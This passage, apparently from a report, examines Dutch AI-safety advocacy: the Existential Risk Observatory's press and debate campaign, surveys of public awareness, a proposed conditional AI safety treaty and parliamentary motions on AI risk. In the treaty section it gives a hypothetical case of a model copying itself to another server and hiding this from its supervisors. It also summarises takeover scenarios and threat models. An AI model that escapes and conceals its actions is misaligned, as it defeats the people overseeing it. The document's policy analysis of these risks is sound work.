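
### The dispute over publicity

Many effective altruists thought seeking press coverage of existential risk could do more harm than good. Journalists might misunderstand a complicated argument, choose an embarrassing quotation or fit the subject into a story they had already planned. Politicians and activists might attach the phrase "existential risk" to unrelated proposals until it meant little. Some also worried about information hazards, which are facts that become dangerous when the wrong people learn them.

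When someone on the movement's forum raised the worries about the press, the Observatory answered that more than 90 per cent of the few dozen mainstream articles it had seen, apart from its own, did not have these problems. The two agreed that opinion articles avoid most of the danger because the campaigners write the text themselves. On information hazards, the Observatory said it could communicate responsibly, as research institutes already did.

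The Observatory's count is useful evidence against the fear that journalists constantly misquote people, but the Observatory judged the articles itself and had an interest in the result. The count is also weak evidence about polarisation, because a journalist can quote everyone correctly and still give readers the impression that AI safety is one political party's cause. This could become more likely as the subject becomes more prominent.

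After its 2023 debate, the Observatory argued that a badly organised event would most likely just have less effect. Journalists would stay away and the hall would be half empty, but nobody would be worse off. It therefore advised others to do too much rather than too little. This advice is plausible for a single evening in a debating centre, but a protest movement has more ways to do damage because its organisers cannot control what every supporter says or does.

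PauseAI acknowledges these dangers in its June 2026 appeal, which lists polarisation, general hostility to technology and association with violence as ways its movement could fail. To prevent this, PauseAI seeks support across the political spectrum, refuses to work with anyone who advocates violence, and can withdraw a national group's right to use its name. It considers the risk worth taking because politicians who privately agree with AI safety experts have little reason to act until voters demand it. As evidence, it cites a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its position but asked for more public support. This fits the argument, but the request could also have been a polite way of declining to act.

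Dutch effective altruists were more comfortable with publicity for their own movement. By early 2023 they had been the subject of a magazine cover story and two long newspaper features, and the writer Rutger Bregman had spoken to about 500 people at an event in Utrecht. *Updates from the Dutch EA community* recommends finding a well-known supporter. Other articles were critical, and the board of Effective Altruism Netherlands replied to one in NRC. The coverage did not show how the press would treat a demand to stop AI development.

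### Dutch members in 2025 and 2026

Effective Altruism Netherlands gives campaigners a place to meet, but its priorities for 2026 are courses, events, evaluation, fundraising and recruiting staff, with no AI campaign among them. EA Amsterdam has hosted a talk by Marnix van der Schoot of PauseAI, followed by a discussion. The group's *Should we pause AI?* records 18 attendees. Attending doesn't imply support for a pause, and even if all 18 supported one, they would be a small part of a community of 750.

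Members have put more visible effort into AI safety careers and organisations. People from the community founded Aithos, a research organisation that grew out of a 2024 retreat. Community members also founded the Dutch Network for AI Safety, whose launch Effective Altruism Netherlands co-hosted with BlueDot Impact. In 2025, three co-working days for people in AI safety drew 44 people in total, only 9 per cent of whom were new to effective altruism.

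Outside researchers, who did not know which organisation they were evaluating, interviewed 24 people who had taken part in Effective Altruism Netherlands' activities over the previous three to four years. Eighteen of the 24 linked these activities to a change in their career or education, and many of the changes were towards AI safety. Herbert and mariekedev's review also describes six careers. Three of the six people went into AI safety, as a researcher, a policy researcher and the co-director of a community group in Amsterdam. None joined PauseAI or the Observatory. The six cases are not a representative sample, and Effective Altruism Netherlands has a reason to choose impressive ones, since its main funder asks for 12 case studies a year.

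A career in AI safety is hard to start in the Netherlands. The groups in the 2023 forum complained of too few jobs and too few senior academics willing to supervise projects. In the later interviews, people also worried that there were too many applicants for work in the fields effective altruists favour. The researcher in Herbert and mariekedev's review said he would probably not have changed career without the community and its shared office, because the country had so few junior positions.

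## The Existential Risk Observatory's media campaign

Otto Barten, who started the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in May 2021, came to AI safety from engineering and business. He studied theoretical physics in Groningen and sustainable energy technology in Delft, then worked as an energy engineer and data scientist, according to the podcast London Futurists, which later interviewed him. He had also founded and sold a smart-charging company for electric cars. When the Observatory started, its treasurer was an entrepreneur and its secretary worked for a large publisher.

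The Existential Risk Observatory told effective altruists that most people had never heard of existential risk because AI safety researchers understandably put their research first. Barten and his colleagues expected wider awareness to bring in more talent, money and institutes, and to make governments give the problem higher priority. They knew of no other organisation that focused on explaining existential risk to the general public.

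This plan works only if newspapers print the warnings, readers take them seriously, some of those readers act, and their actions lower the risk. The Observatory has gathered a fair amount of evidence about the first two steps and much less about the last two.

### From opinion articles to politicians

The Observatory began with a website, a board and a legal entity. It then asked academics who already knew the subject for endorsements, which gave the unknown group some authority. It also hired a freelance media strategist, a well-known former journalist and former member of parliament who therefore knew both the media and the politicians it wanted to reach.

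Barten and his colleagues wrote opinion articles that warned about AGI as explicitly as the strategist thought wise, sometimes with an academic as co-author. Leading newspapers printed four of the first six. The articles also proposed measures for the Dutch government, such as funding more AI safety research, which the House of Representatives later requested in a motion.

In 2022 a technology and privacy columnist at NRC Handelsblad treated the risk from AGI as real. The Existential Risk Observatory also met the chairwoman of the parliamentary committee on digital affairs. It described the link between a published article and a policy meeting as "direct". An article in a national paper gives a politician's assistant a reason to answer an email, but the Observatory also had a former parliamentarian working for it at the time, so the articles may not fully explain the meetings.

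### Nine articles instead of seven

The Observatory's first target was to increase the number of articles mentioning existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by at least 25 per cent by the end of March 2022. It counted seven articles about existential risk and AI published in the national printed press in 2021 without its help. It had added two more, an increase of 29 per cent, which met the target. One appeared in De Telegraaf, the country's largest newspaper, and the other in the Amsterdam paper Het Parool.

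Because the base is only seven articles, each extra article adds 14 percentage points to the increase. If newspapers print seven such articles in an average year, totals of five or nine are unremarkable even without a campaign, so a rise from seven to nine would not normally be evidence of a trend. In this case the Observatory's own people wrote the two extra articles, so the 29 per cent increase measures their output. Articles by journalists with no connection to the campaign would be better evidence that it had changed the debate, and the NRC column is one possible example.

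The Observatory also estimated its reach. The two papers claimed about 1.2 million readers between them, and the Observatory cited research in which 15 to 20 per cent of readers changed their opinion after reading an opinion article, and about half of those changes lasted. Multiplying these figures gives 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of opinion, but only if every reader of the papers read the article. If one in ten did, the result would be 9,000 to 12,000.

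For 2022 the Observatory compared six countries where it could work. It rated each on necessity, which depended mainly on the size of the economy and the country's importance for regulation, and on its own capacity to get results there. The Netherlands scored relatively low on necessity and relatively high on capacity. China scored high on necessity and low on capacity, and the United States scored high on necessity and medium on capacity. The Observatory had started in the Netherlands because its founders had a network there. It decided to continue there because it thought it could succeed, and to expand to the United States.

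The expansion gave the Observatory access to much larger publications. In November 2024, Barten reported four articles in Time magazine, one of them written with PauseAI's founder, and about 20 other media items in two years. He estimated that $35,000 would pay for roughly two more articles in leading media and ten in smaller ones.

### The evenings at Pakhuis de Zwijger

In 2023 the Observatory held a public debate at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debating centre in Amsterdam. It wanted recognised authorities on AI risk to influence members of parliament by appearing on stage with them. The main speaker was the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who took part by video link.

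The evening opened with an introductory talk and some documentary fragments, followed by Russell's lecture and questions from the audience. Then came a panel of five:

- Queeny Rajkowski, a VVD member of parliament who dealt with digitisation and cybersecurity
- Lammert van Raan, a member of parliament for the Party for the Animals
- Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology
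- Nandi Robijns, who had a master's degree in AI and worked at the interior ministry
- Tim Bakker, the machine learning researcher from the University of Amsterdam

The moderator already knew the subject, and the organisers had sent the panel their questions in advance. The event had a budget of less than €2,000. Tickets were free, and all 320 seats were booked.

The Observatory chose not to invite a sceptic. It said that a sceptic might have reduced the chance of achieving its goals, and that people could already hear the opposing position in many other debates and articles. Several audience members said afterwards that they would have preferred more debate, since most of the panel agreed with each other.

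This was a reasonable choice for a lobbying event but a poor one for informing politicians. An MP who hears only one side does not learn which objections to expect or how good the answers are. Müller and Cannon had published their objection in Eindhoven two years earlier, so the organisers could easily have found a serious opponent. The politicians' favourable reaction would also be stronger evidence if somebody had argued against Russell in front of them.

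Both MPs initiated a follow-up meeting with the organisers and the other panellists, and one proposed "what politics should do" as its subject. They came from the largest governing party and a left-wing party concerned with animals and climate, so there was interest on both sides of the House. The Observatory wrote that AI risk was one of perhaps fifty issues for these politicians, who probably did not yet understand it thoroughly and were unlikely to introduce solutions themselves. It hoped that they would meet more experts and use what they heard in parliamentary questions and motions.

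The debate also reached journalists. One told the organisers that existential risk from AI was "now suddenly a thing", and another interviewed Russell afterwards.

The main speaker at the second evening was Connor Leahy, head of the London AI safety company Conjecture, who also appeared remotely. Pakhuis de Zwijger's programme lists Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, Brakel and PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma as the other speakers. The programme begins with the statement that people increasingly recognise AI's existential risks, so this evening too was about what to do rather than whether the danger was real. Dekker-Abdulaziz had already tabled her motion on safety research, so the evening could not have prompted it.

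By November 2024 the Observatory had held four debates. The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, had spoken at them, and journalists from Time and The Economist had taken part. The Observatory timed some of the debates to take place before the international government summits on AI safety. Barten now put the cost of an event at around $20,000, including the organisers' working hours, which the budget for the first debate had left out.

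### Georgiadis's experiment

Alexia Georgiadis ran an experiment for the Observatory to test whether people changed their minds, which published articles and well-attended events do not show. Otto Barten's *Paper Summary* (2023) describes the experiment.

She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Each of the ten surveys tested one article or video on 50 people. The three videos were a warning by Elon Musk, a film by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's fears. The seven articles included two from the Dutch newspaper Trouw and one from AD.

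Before and after reading or watching the material, participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the probability that AI would do so. On average, their estimate rose by about half, from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

Georgiadis counted participants as more aware on the ranking question if they moved AI up their list or added it for the first time. On average, 40 per cent did so, from 26 per cent for the least effective item to 64 per cent for the most effective. Videos worked better than articles, and women and people with a bachelor's degree changed their estimates more than others. Participants who had become more aware widely supported government regulation of AI, but the share who wanted the military involved in its development did not grow.

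The experiment had no control group to answer the same questions twice with something unrelated in between, such as an article about house prices. If that group's average estimate had risen by two points, the warnings would have accounted for only 4.8 of the 6.8 points. Such a rise is quite likely because the first questionnaire had already asked how probable it was that AI would cause extinction, so everyone had AI in mind when they ranked the causes a second time. Many participants must also have guessed what the researcher hoped to find.

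Georgiadis's way of counting changes could also exaggerate the effect. She recorded greater awareness if someone's estimate of the probability rose, but no effect if it fell. Suppose an article changes nobody's mind, but half of the readers give a slightly different number the second time. About half of those numbers will be higher, so a quarter of all readers will appear to have become more aware. The average estimates do not have this problem, because the decreases cancel out the increases.

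The sample was also small and unrepresentative. With 50 people per survey, chance can shift a result of 40 per cent by about 14 points in either direction, so most of the differences between individual articles could be due to chance. Peter Wildeford, who commented on the summary, warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Georgiadis found that responses varied with education, so the average for the whole population could be higher or lower than hers.

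The Observatory assumes, from earlier research on other media, that about half of such an effect lasts, which would leave a rise of 3.4 points. The experiment did not test this assumption, because nobody surveyed the participants again a week or a year later.

The Observatory later tested its own articles on groups of 50 and found that 34 to 50 per cent of readers began to connect AI with human extinction. Barten calls this the "conversion rate". It applies to people who agreed to read an article for a survey, whereas newspaper readers can stop after the headline.

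The experiment is good evidence that a short article or video can make people give AI more weight when asked about extinction immediately afterwards. It does not show how large the effect is outside a survey or whether any of it lasts until an election.

### Awareness in the United States

The Observatory has also tracked what Americans think without showing them anything first. It asks them to list the three events they consider most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. People count as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers, but "technology" is too vague. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, published after the summer of 2026, gives these results:

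| Date | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

The question does not suggest AI, so it avoids the main fault of the before-and-after experiment. But "awareness" is a misleading name for what it measures. People count as aware if they write "robots" after watching *The Terminator*, but not if they have read books on AI risk and found them unconvincing.

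The Observatory calls the method rough, noting that some participants do not take the questions seriously or contradict themselves. It does not consider the 34 per cent very meaningful on its own, but has more confidence in the upward trend. It writes that it ran four surveys, although it lists five results.

The latest survey had 300 participants, which gives a margin of error of about five points. If the earlier samples were of similar size, the rise from 12 to 15 per cent could be chance, but the rise from 24 to 34 per cent is probably real, at least among the kind of people who use Prolific. The claim that awareness is growing faster than before is based mainly on the last two surveys, and the Observatory presents it as speculative.

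An independent British survey supports the general level of the earlier figures. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked almost the same question of 1,452 adults, also recruited through Prolific. Unlike the earlier surveys, they weighted the answers by age, education, vote and other characteristics to match the population. They estimated that 9 per cent of British adults would name AI, against 58 per cent for climate change, 42 per cent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37 per cent for pandemics. When the polling company YouGov offered people a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17 per cent picked AI. Some people apparently find the danger plausible when they see it on a list, but either don't think of it themselves or are afraid of looking silly if they name it.

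Elsey and Moss also cite the Observatory's early figure for the Netherlands, where 11 per cent named AI, compared with 7 per cent in the United States. The Dutch may have been slightly more worried from the beginning, but in samples of this size a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

None of these surveys shows what the Observatory's work contributed. The Observatory attributes the latest American rise mainly to faster progress in AI and to press coverage of what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026. A few dozen articles could not plausibly have produced a change that large in a country of more than 300 million people.

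### Whether warnings of extinction lead to action

The Observatory assumes that people who know about the risk will demand that politicians reduce it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure and are unlikely to do so. They accept that extinction is possible and work for organisations that want stricter AI policy, so their objection is about tactics.

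They give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death and may defend themselves against a message that reminds them of it. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of accelerating AI progress seem unrealistic. Finally, people pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to test 18 short messages they had written, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs and children did best. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups.

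This method is good at ranking messages, because participants cannot call all of them important. For the same reason, it does not measure how persuasive any message is on its own. Even if all six themes would move people to sign a petition, one would still come last. The researchers also did not observe whether anyone signed a petition or wrote to a politician. They tested only three messages on extinction, and a better-written one might have scored higher.

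Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the three psychological mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion although its subject was mass death. They attribute its influence to many viewers' memories of the bombed cities of the Second World War. If this explanation is right, extinction warnings could also become more effective once people have seen AI systems get out of control on a smaller scale. Their survey took place before the incidents of 2026.

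Other research is more favourable to the Observatory's approach. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a master's student at Oxford reports a study of 1,200 Americans in which fear and a credible message were the most important factors in making people see AI as a risk. Convincing them that regulation would work seemed even more important for gaining their support for it. The Rathenau Instituut had reported that some experts thought talk of extinction distracted from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim, and according to the University of Zurich, people who read apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to existing problems. However, this result concerns public attention and doesn't show how politicians divide their time and research budgets.

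Trippenbach and colleagues propose to campaign first on jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to get safety tests, audits and liability rules that would also cover catastrophic risks. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. The Observatory would have to hide its main concern to follow this advice, and a campaign about jobs might not lead to rules on loss of control.

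The criticism also applies more to mass movements than to the Observatory's work in the Netherlands. To get a meeting in The Hague, Barten had to interest a few editors, columnists and members of parliament, so the message the average citizen preferred was not very important. The criticism is more serious for the plan to change United States policy through public awareness. The Observatory replies that in its past studies, people who were aware of the risk often supported far-reaching measures, including a government-imposed pause. But people who support a pause in a survey can still vote on other issues.

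### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Observatory originally asked for attention and research money. In November 2024 Barten proposed a specific international agreement in the Observatory's Time article *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*. He based it on the "if-then commitment", which Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others had recommended in the journal Science. In such a commitment, a developer or country promises in advance what it will do if an AI system turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. Under the proposed treaty, the United States, China and other countries would stop dangerous development once AI came too close to escaping human control.

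*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops this proposal after comparing others. It starts with the amount of computation used to train a model, because more computation tends to produce more capable models and requires large numbers of chips that governments can trace. Developers could continue work on a model that passes a threshold, but under supervision. The lowest thresholds in the proposals reviewed range from 10^21 operations to PauseAI's 10^25, which is 10,000 times higher. The paper leaves the number to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan. The institutes would also have to revise it, since better algorithms can produce the same capabilities with less computation.

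In a hypothetical case under the treaty, a company wants to train a model above the threshold. Its cloud provider reports how much computation the company is using, and accredited private auditors check whether the company protects the model against theft and has sound procedures for managing risk. During training, an AI safety institute tests the model at agreed intervals, with access to its inner workings. In the third test, the model copies itself to another server and conceals this from its supervisors. The institute decides that the risk is unacceptable, and the country's government must ensure that the company stops. Ideally, the same rules would apply to an army developing a model.

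Other countries would want to check that the company had stopped. They could track chip sales through customs and financial records, monitor remotely for data centres and their energy use, and carry out inspections, possibly through an international body that both sides trusted more than they trusted each other. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible of these methods. Chips that report their own location or activity might help later, but they need more research. Each government would still be responsible for enforcing the treaty on its own territory.

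The usual objection is that governments would not sign such a treaty, or would cheat. A country that secretly continued could gain a commercial or military advantage. Cheating may also be hard to detect, according to the description of the podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*. Barten conceded in a Time article that getting China and other countries to accept and enforce the treaty would be a major geopolitical challenge. Some of the researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues reviewed think that binding treaties are unrealistic for now and prefer voluntary standards and declarations.

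The treaty's conditional form is meant to make signing easier. The opinion article *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and that the treaty would restrict development only when a serious threat is close. A government that thinks AGI is decades away would therefore expect to give up little by signing. It would still have to accept audits and inspections from the first day, which is a lot to ask of two military rivals.

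Even if every country were honest, someone would have to recognise when to stop. Scholefield and colleagues admit that the science of testing models is immature. A small change in a test's wording can considerably alter the result, and nobody can foresee every dangerous capability. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. A worrying result does not prove danger either, because a model that answers difficult biology questions may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

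The proposal contains two different standards. It requires institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so the developer has to prove safety, but it also requires countries to pause development if an institute determines that the risk is unacceptable, so the institute has to prove danger. With current tests, an institute will often be unable to establish either. If development must stop when the institute is uncertain, the treaty would be close to the general pause that PauseAI wants. If development may continue, a company could train a dangerous model because nobody had proved the danger in time.

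In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*, Otto Barten (2024) replied to a reader who complained that the article promised a solution but left the crucial decision to others. Barten said he had wanted to sketch the outlines of a solution, and agreed that others still had to work out when to pause.

### Takeover scenarios

The Observatory has since started working on that question itself. On 22 January 2026, it and PauseAI launched TakeOverBench, a website that collects results from existing tests of AI systems and relates them to ways AI could seize power. Otto Barten's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (2026) starts from a 2023 paper's list of nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, long-term planning and a system's ability to spread copies of itself.

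TakeOverBench describes four takeover scenarios and the capabilities each would require. In one, an AI system gains access to weapons of mass destruction, which would require it to understand its own situation, plan far ahead and break into computers, among other things. The site also shows how many months ago each test was last updated, because many become outdated within months.

The website does not yet measure how close a takeover is. A model's score on a hacking test may double without anyone knowing what score would be enough to carry out the scenario. The Observatory acknowledges this, saying that researchers have hardly analysed takeover scenarios scientifically and that each scenario would need its own danger levels and possibly new tests.

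In 2026 the Observatory began a review of threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Its partners are the research group MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute. *Solving the Right Problem*, a paper by the three organisations, explains that researchers and policymakers may be working with different scenarios without realising it. Guarding a laboratory makes sense if the expected threat is a single system escaping from it, but a gradual takeover of the economy by millions of commercial systems would call for quite different rules.

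The team registered its method in advance. It searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, and asked experts to suggest work it had missed. It had not yet fully reviewed the documents it found. The review is the first of several planned papers meant to identify disagreements and move researchers towards consensus. An AI safety institute could use such a consensus to decide which capabilities should trigger a pause, although researchers may agree on how a catastrophe could happen and still disagree about how likely it is.

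## AI risk in the House of Representatives, 2023 to 2026

The Existential Risk Observatory hoped that the politicians at its first debate would use what they heard there in questions and motions. By then the House of Representatives had already adopted one motion on AI safety research. In May 2024 it adopted another, which mentioned the risk of people losing their grip on advanced autonomous systems. The House voted on these six motions between 2023 and 2025:

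| No. | Vote | Sponsors | Main request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 986 | 4 April 2023 | Dekker-Abdulaziz | Encourage research on AI safety | Adopted unanimously |
| 996 | 4 April 2023 | Van Weerdenburg, Van Haga | Set up the AI coordination centre proposed by the WRR | Rejected |
| 1002 | 4 April 2023 | Rajkowski, Dekker-Abdulaziz | List the harmful effects of AI and discuss them with organisations | Adopted, one group against |
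| 1003 | 4 April 2023 | Dekker-Abdulaziz, Rajkowski | Develop a single vision on new AI products | Adopted, one group against |
| 1160 | 14 May 2024 | Six Dijkstra, Ceder, Rajkowski, Kathmann | Study the threats from AI and draw up an international strategy | Adopted, one party against |
| 1403 | 2 October 2025 | Kathmann, Six Dijkstra | Set up an independent AI council | Adopted, five parties against |

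### Seventeen seconds for safety research

Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled the motion on AI safety research on 28 March 2023, in a two-minute debate about the government's use of algorithms. According to the official record, the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023), she had asked for the debate because her party, the liberal D66, was worried about TikTok. She read out a motion on access to personal data, said she had 17 seconds left for her second, and then read out the one on AI safety.

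Nobody debated the safety motion, and the only question Dekker-Abdulaziz received was about the other motion. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, responded to the safety motion in two sentences and left the decision to the House. She described it as a proposal to do a study on AI safety, but Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked the government to see how it could encourage new scientific research. A ministry can commission a study and be finished within a year, while encouraging research means getting scientists to work on a subject for much longer, usually with grants.

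The rest of the debate was mostly about algorithms that public bodies were already using. Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party described a Rotterdam program for detecting welfare fraud that gave high scores to single women with a second nationality. Stephan van Baarle of DENK and Barbara Kathmann of the Labour Party tabled four motions for firmer rules, and Van Baarle complained that Van Huffelen kept referring him to the future European AI Act. She replied that the Act and a Council of Europe treaty should prevent a repeat of the benefits scandal at the tax authority. The text of Dekker-Abdulaziz's safety motion did not mention the scandal.

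The House adopted her motion unanimously a week later (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, 2023). That result looks less impressive because the votes on motions from the same debate mostly followed the advice of the state secretary, Van Huffelen. She had left four motions to the House, and all four passed. She had advised against six, of which five failed and one passed after its sponsor changed the text. The failed motions included a duty for public bodies to register all high-risk algorithms that year and a request for binding safeguards against discrimination. The safety motion imposed no duty on anyone, and Van Huffelen had no objection to it, so no party had much reason to vote against it.

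The motion set no budget or deadline and mentioned NWO, the Dutch research council, only as an example, so the vote is not evidence that safety researchers received any extra money. The government could have carried out the motion by reminding AI researchers that they could already apply to NWO. The council had helped pay for De Cao's work on language models before the vote, so even a new NWO grant for similar research would not prove that the motion had worked.

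### The other votes of April 2023

Members tabled three more motions on 28 March in a separate debate on artificial intelligence. In one, Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV, Geert Wilders's radical-right party, and Wybren van Haga, who led a small right-wing group, asked the government to set up the coordination centre that the WRR had recommended. The motion failed. According to the Tweede Kamer, parties from the Socialists to the PVV voted in favour, while the four governing parties (VVD, D66, CDA and ChristenUnie) and the radical-right FVD voted against.

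The cabinet had already given the centre's work to a committee of civil servants, so the governing parties were defending their own ministers' decision. Still, D66's vote is awkward for Dekker-Abdulaziz, who had cited the WRR a week earlier for a warning about AI alignment that does not appear in its recommendations. Her party then voted against something the WRR did recommend. A centre that followed new developments in AI would also have been an obvious place to monitor the dispute over loss of control.

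The VVD member Queeny Rajkowski took a more practical approach. In the final version of her motion, *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz, 2023), she asked the cabinet to list the negative effects AI use could have on Dutch society. She also wanted the cabinet to ask organisations what they were doing to reduce the risks before the AI Act took effect, and to report to the House by the summer of 2023. Her request covered AI that people use, so it would not include a model that misbehaves while its developer is still training it.

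Dekker-Abdulaziz's other motion asked for a single government vision on new AI products. She and Rajkowski each signed the other's motion before the vote, and only Van Haga's group opposed the two motions. In the next parliamentary year the government published its vision on generative AI, which fits that request.

### The motion on losing grip

In April 2024 Jesse Six Dijkstra of NSC, a party Pieter Omtzigt had founded the year before, took the subject in a new direction. He, Don Ceder of the ChristenUnie and Rajkowski tabled the first version of a motion, *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* (Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski, 2024), on 22 April. Kathmann, by then a member for the joint group GroenLinks-PvdA, added her name to the final version, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* (Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues, 2024), on 14 May, but the text otherwise stayed the same.

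The sponsors noted that most advanced AI development happens outside the Netherlands and Europe. They feared that it could disrupt society, for example through automated cyber sabotage, mass surveillance or large disinformation campaigns. They were also concerned that people could lose their grip on advanced autonomous systems, which is close to what campaigners mean by loss of control. Sabotage, surveillance and disinformation all involve somebody using AI to do harm, whereas a system can escape its developers' control without anybody wanting it to.

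On this basis, the sponsors asked the government to examine how AI could threaten society and the democratic rule of law, and which protective measures would suit the Netherlands. They also asked it to draw up an international AI strategy, in addition to its existing cyber strategy, for the diplomacy needed to counter the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems worldwide.

Taken literally, the second request is ambitious. Dutch diplomats would have to try to stop companies in California or China from building certain systems, even if nobody in the Netherlands ever used them. But the sponsors did not define a "disruptive autonomous system". The term could cover a drone that picks its own targets, a program that attacks power stations, or an AGI that nobody can switch off. For drones, the government could work through the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. For an AGI,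 it would need something more like the treaty that Barten proposed. A member who cared only about drones could vote for the motion without supporting such a treaty.

Every party except FVD voted for the motion on 14 May, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Ongecorrigeerd stenogram* (2024). Its vagueness probably helped, as did its sponsors, who came from two prospective governing parties, a small Christian party and the largest party of the left. Kathmann, who signed the motion, had spent the March 2023 debate demanding action against discriminatory algorithms, so at least for her, concern about present harms did not rule out concern about future loss of control.

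### The security services' analysis

On 9 December 2024, the government answered the request for a threat study with *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (AIVD, MIVD en NCTV, 2024). The AIVD and the MIVD are the civilian and military intelligence services, and the NCTV coordinates the response to terrorism and other national security threats. The study compared AI to electricity, the combustion engine and the computer, much as the WRR had in 2021.

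The justice minister sent the analysis to the House, also on behalf of the interior and defence ministers. According to the covering letter, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2024), the three organisations examined how AI affects six national security interests. The Dutch state uses these categories, which include territorial security, economic security, and social and political stability, for all kinds of threats.

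Their main conclusion was that AI very probably strengthens existing threats, as Security Management's *AI versterkt bestaande dreigingen voor nationale veiligheid* reported. This helps answer the part of the motion about sabotage and disinformation. A hacker who needed a week to find a weak spot in a hospital's network may need an hour with a good model, and the services already know how to look for hackers. The conclusion is less useful for the risk of people losing control of a system, because that would be a new threat. It could happen without a spy or criminal, so better intelligence about them would not help much.

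### What became of the strategy

The strategy took much longer. The government presented it on 3 July 2026, more than two years after the vote. By then a cabinet had fallen, voters had elected a new House, and NSC, which had led the effort, had lost all its seats.

In their covering letter to the Senate, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken, de minister van Buitenlandse Handel* (Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts, 2026), the ministers wrote that the strategy carried out the Six Dijkstra motion and that the security services' analysis had already met the request for a threat study. They also mentioned recent developments in advanced AI models and an increasingly intense public debate, which they illustrated with a papal encyclical of 26 May about protecting human beings in the age of AI.

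The full Dutch text of the government's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* never uses the term "loss of control" or the motion's phrase about losing grip, but three passages come close. The first is about AI systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably. The second lists damage to human autonomy as a risk, next to the energy and land that data centres use. Given that context, it probably refers to people depending too much on AI rather than to machines that resist correction. The third is about international agreements meant to reduce the risk of "uncontrolled escalation". Escalation usually means a worsening conflict, such as one in which two armies' automated systems react to each other faster than their commanders can intervene.

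The passage on unpredictable behaviour suggests that the omission was deliberate. The government's overview of risks refers to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, an assessment by a large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio. That report divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and treats loss of control as a possible malfunction. The government followed the same order but mentioned only errors and unpredictable behaviour as malfunctions. The officials therefore had a discussion of loss of control in front of them and chose milder words. They may have found the evidence too weak or wanted a text that nine or ten ministries could all accept.

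Even so, the strategy contains more about the subject than the Dutch government's announcement, which left out unpredictable behaviour. The strategy also includes some plans that would matter if people started to lose control of AI systems.

The government has promised only to explore whether a Dutch AI safety institute would be desirable and feasible. Under the treaty the Observatory proposes, such institutes would decide when a developer has to stop. A country without its own institute has to rely on tests by other governments or the companies themselves. The government will take into account that several existing bodies already advise it on AI. It also plans to seek a connection with the international network in which these institutes work together on measuring and testing advanced AI.

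The government also plans to explore compute governance with like-minded countries, which means supervising the chips and data centres that companies need to train powerful models. The Netherlands has unusual influence here because ASML, a company near Eindhoven, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. In the strategy, the government presents the chip industry as an economic and diplomatic advantage. It wants compute governance to limit misuse and escalation, and doesn't propose limiting what companies may train.

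The government has gone furthest on autonomous weapons. Since 2024 the Netherlands has chaired the United Nations group of government experts on these weapons, and its term runs until the end of 2026. The experts are considering how existing law applies to the weapons and whether new agreements are necessary. This is the kind of diplomacy that the House requested, if "disruptive autonomous systems" meant weapons.

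For other systems, the strategy mostly calls for more AI development, as long as enough of it happens in Europe, whereas the House's motion had asked for diplomacy to counter the development of some AI systems. The government plans to promote European language models, expand computing infrastructure, help Dutch companies export their products and secure access to the most advanced models from elsewhere. These aims do not strictly contradict the motion, since a country can promote useful systems and oppose dangerous ones, but the government would need to say which systems it opposes. The closest it comes is its plan to use export controls and investment screening against undesirable uses of AI technology, which again concerns how people use a system.

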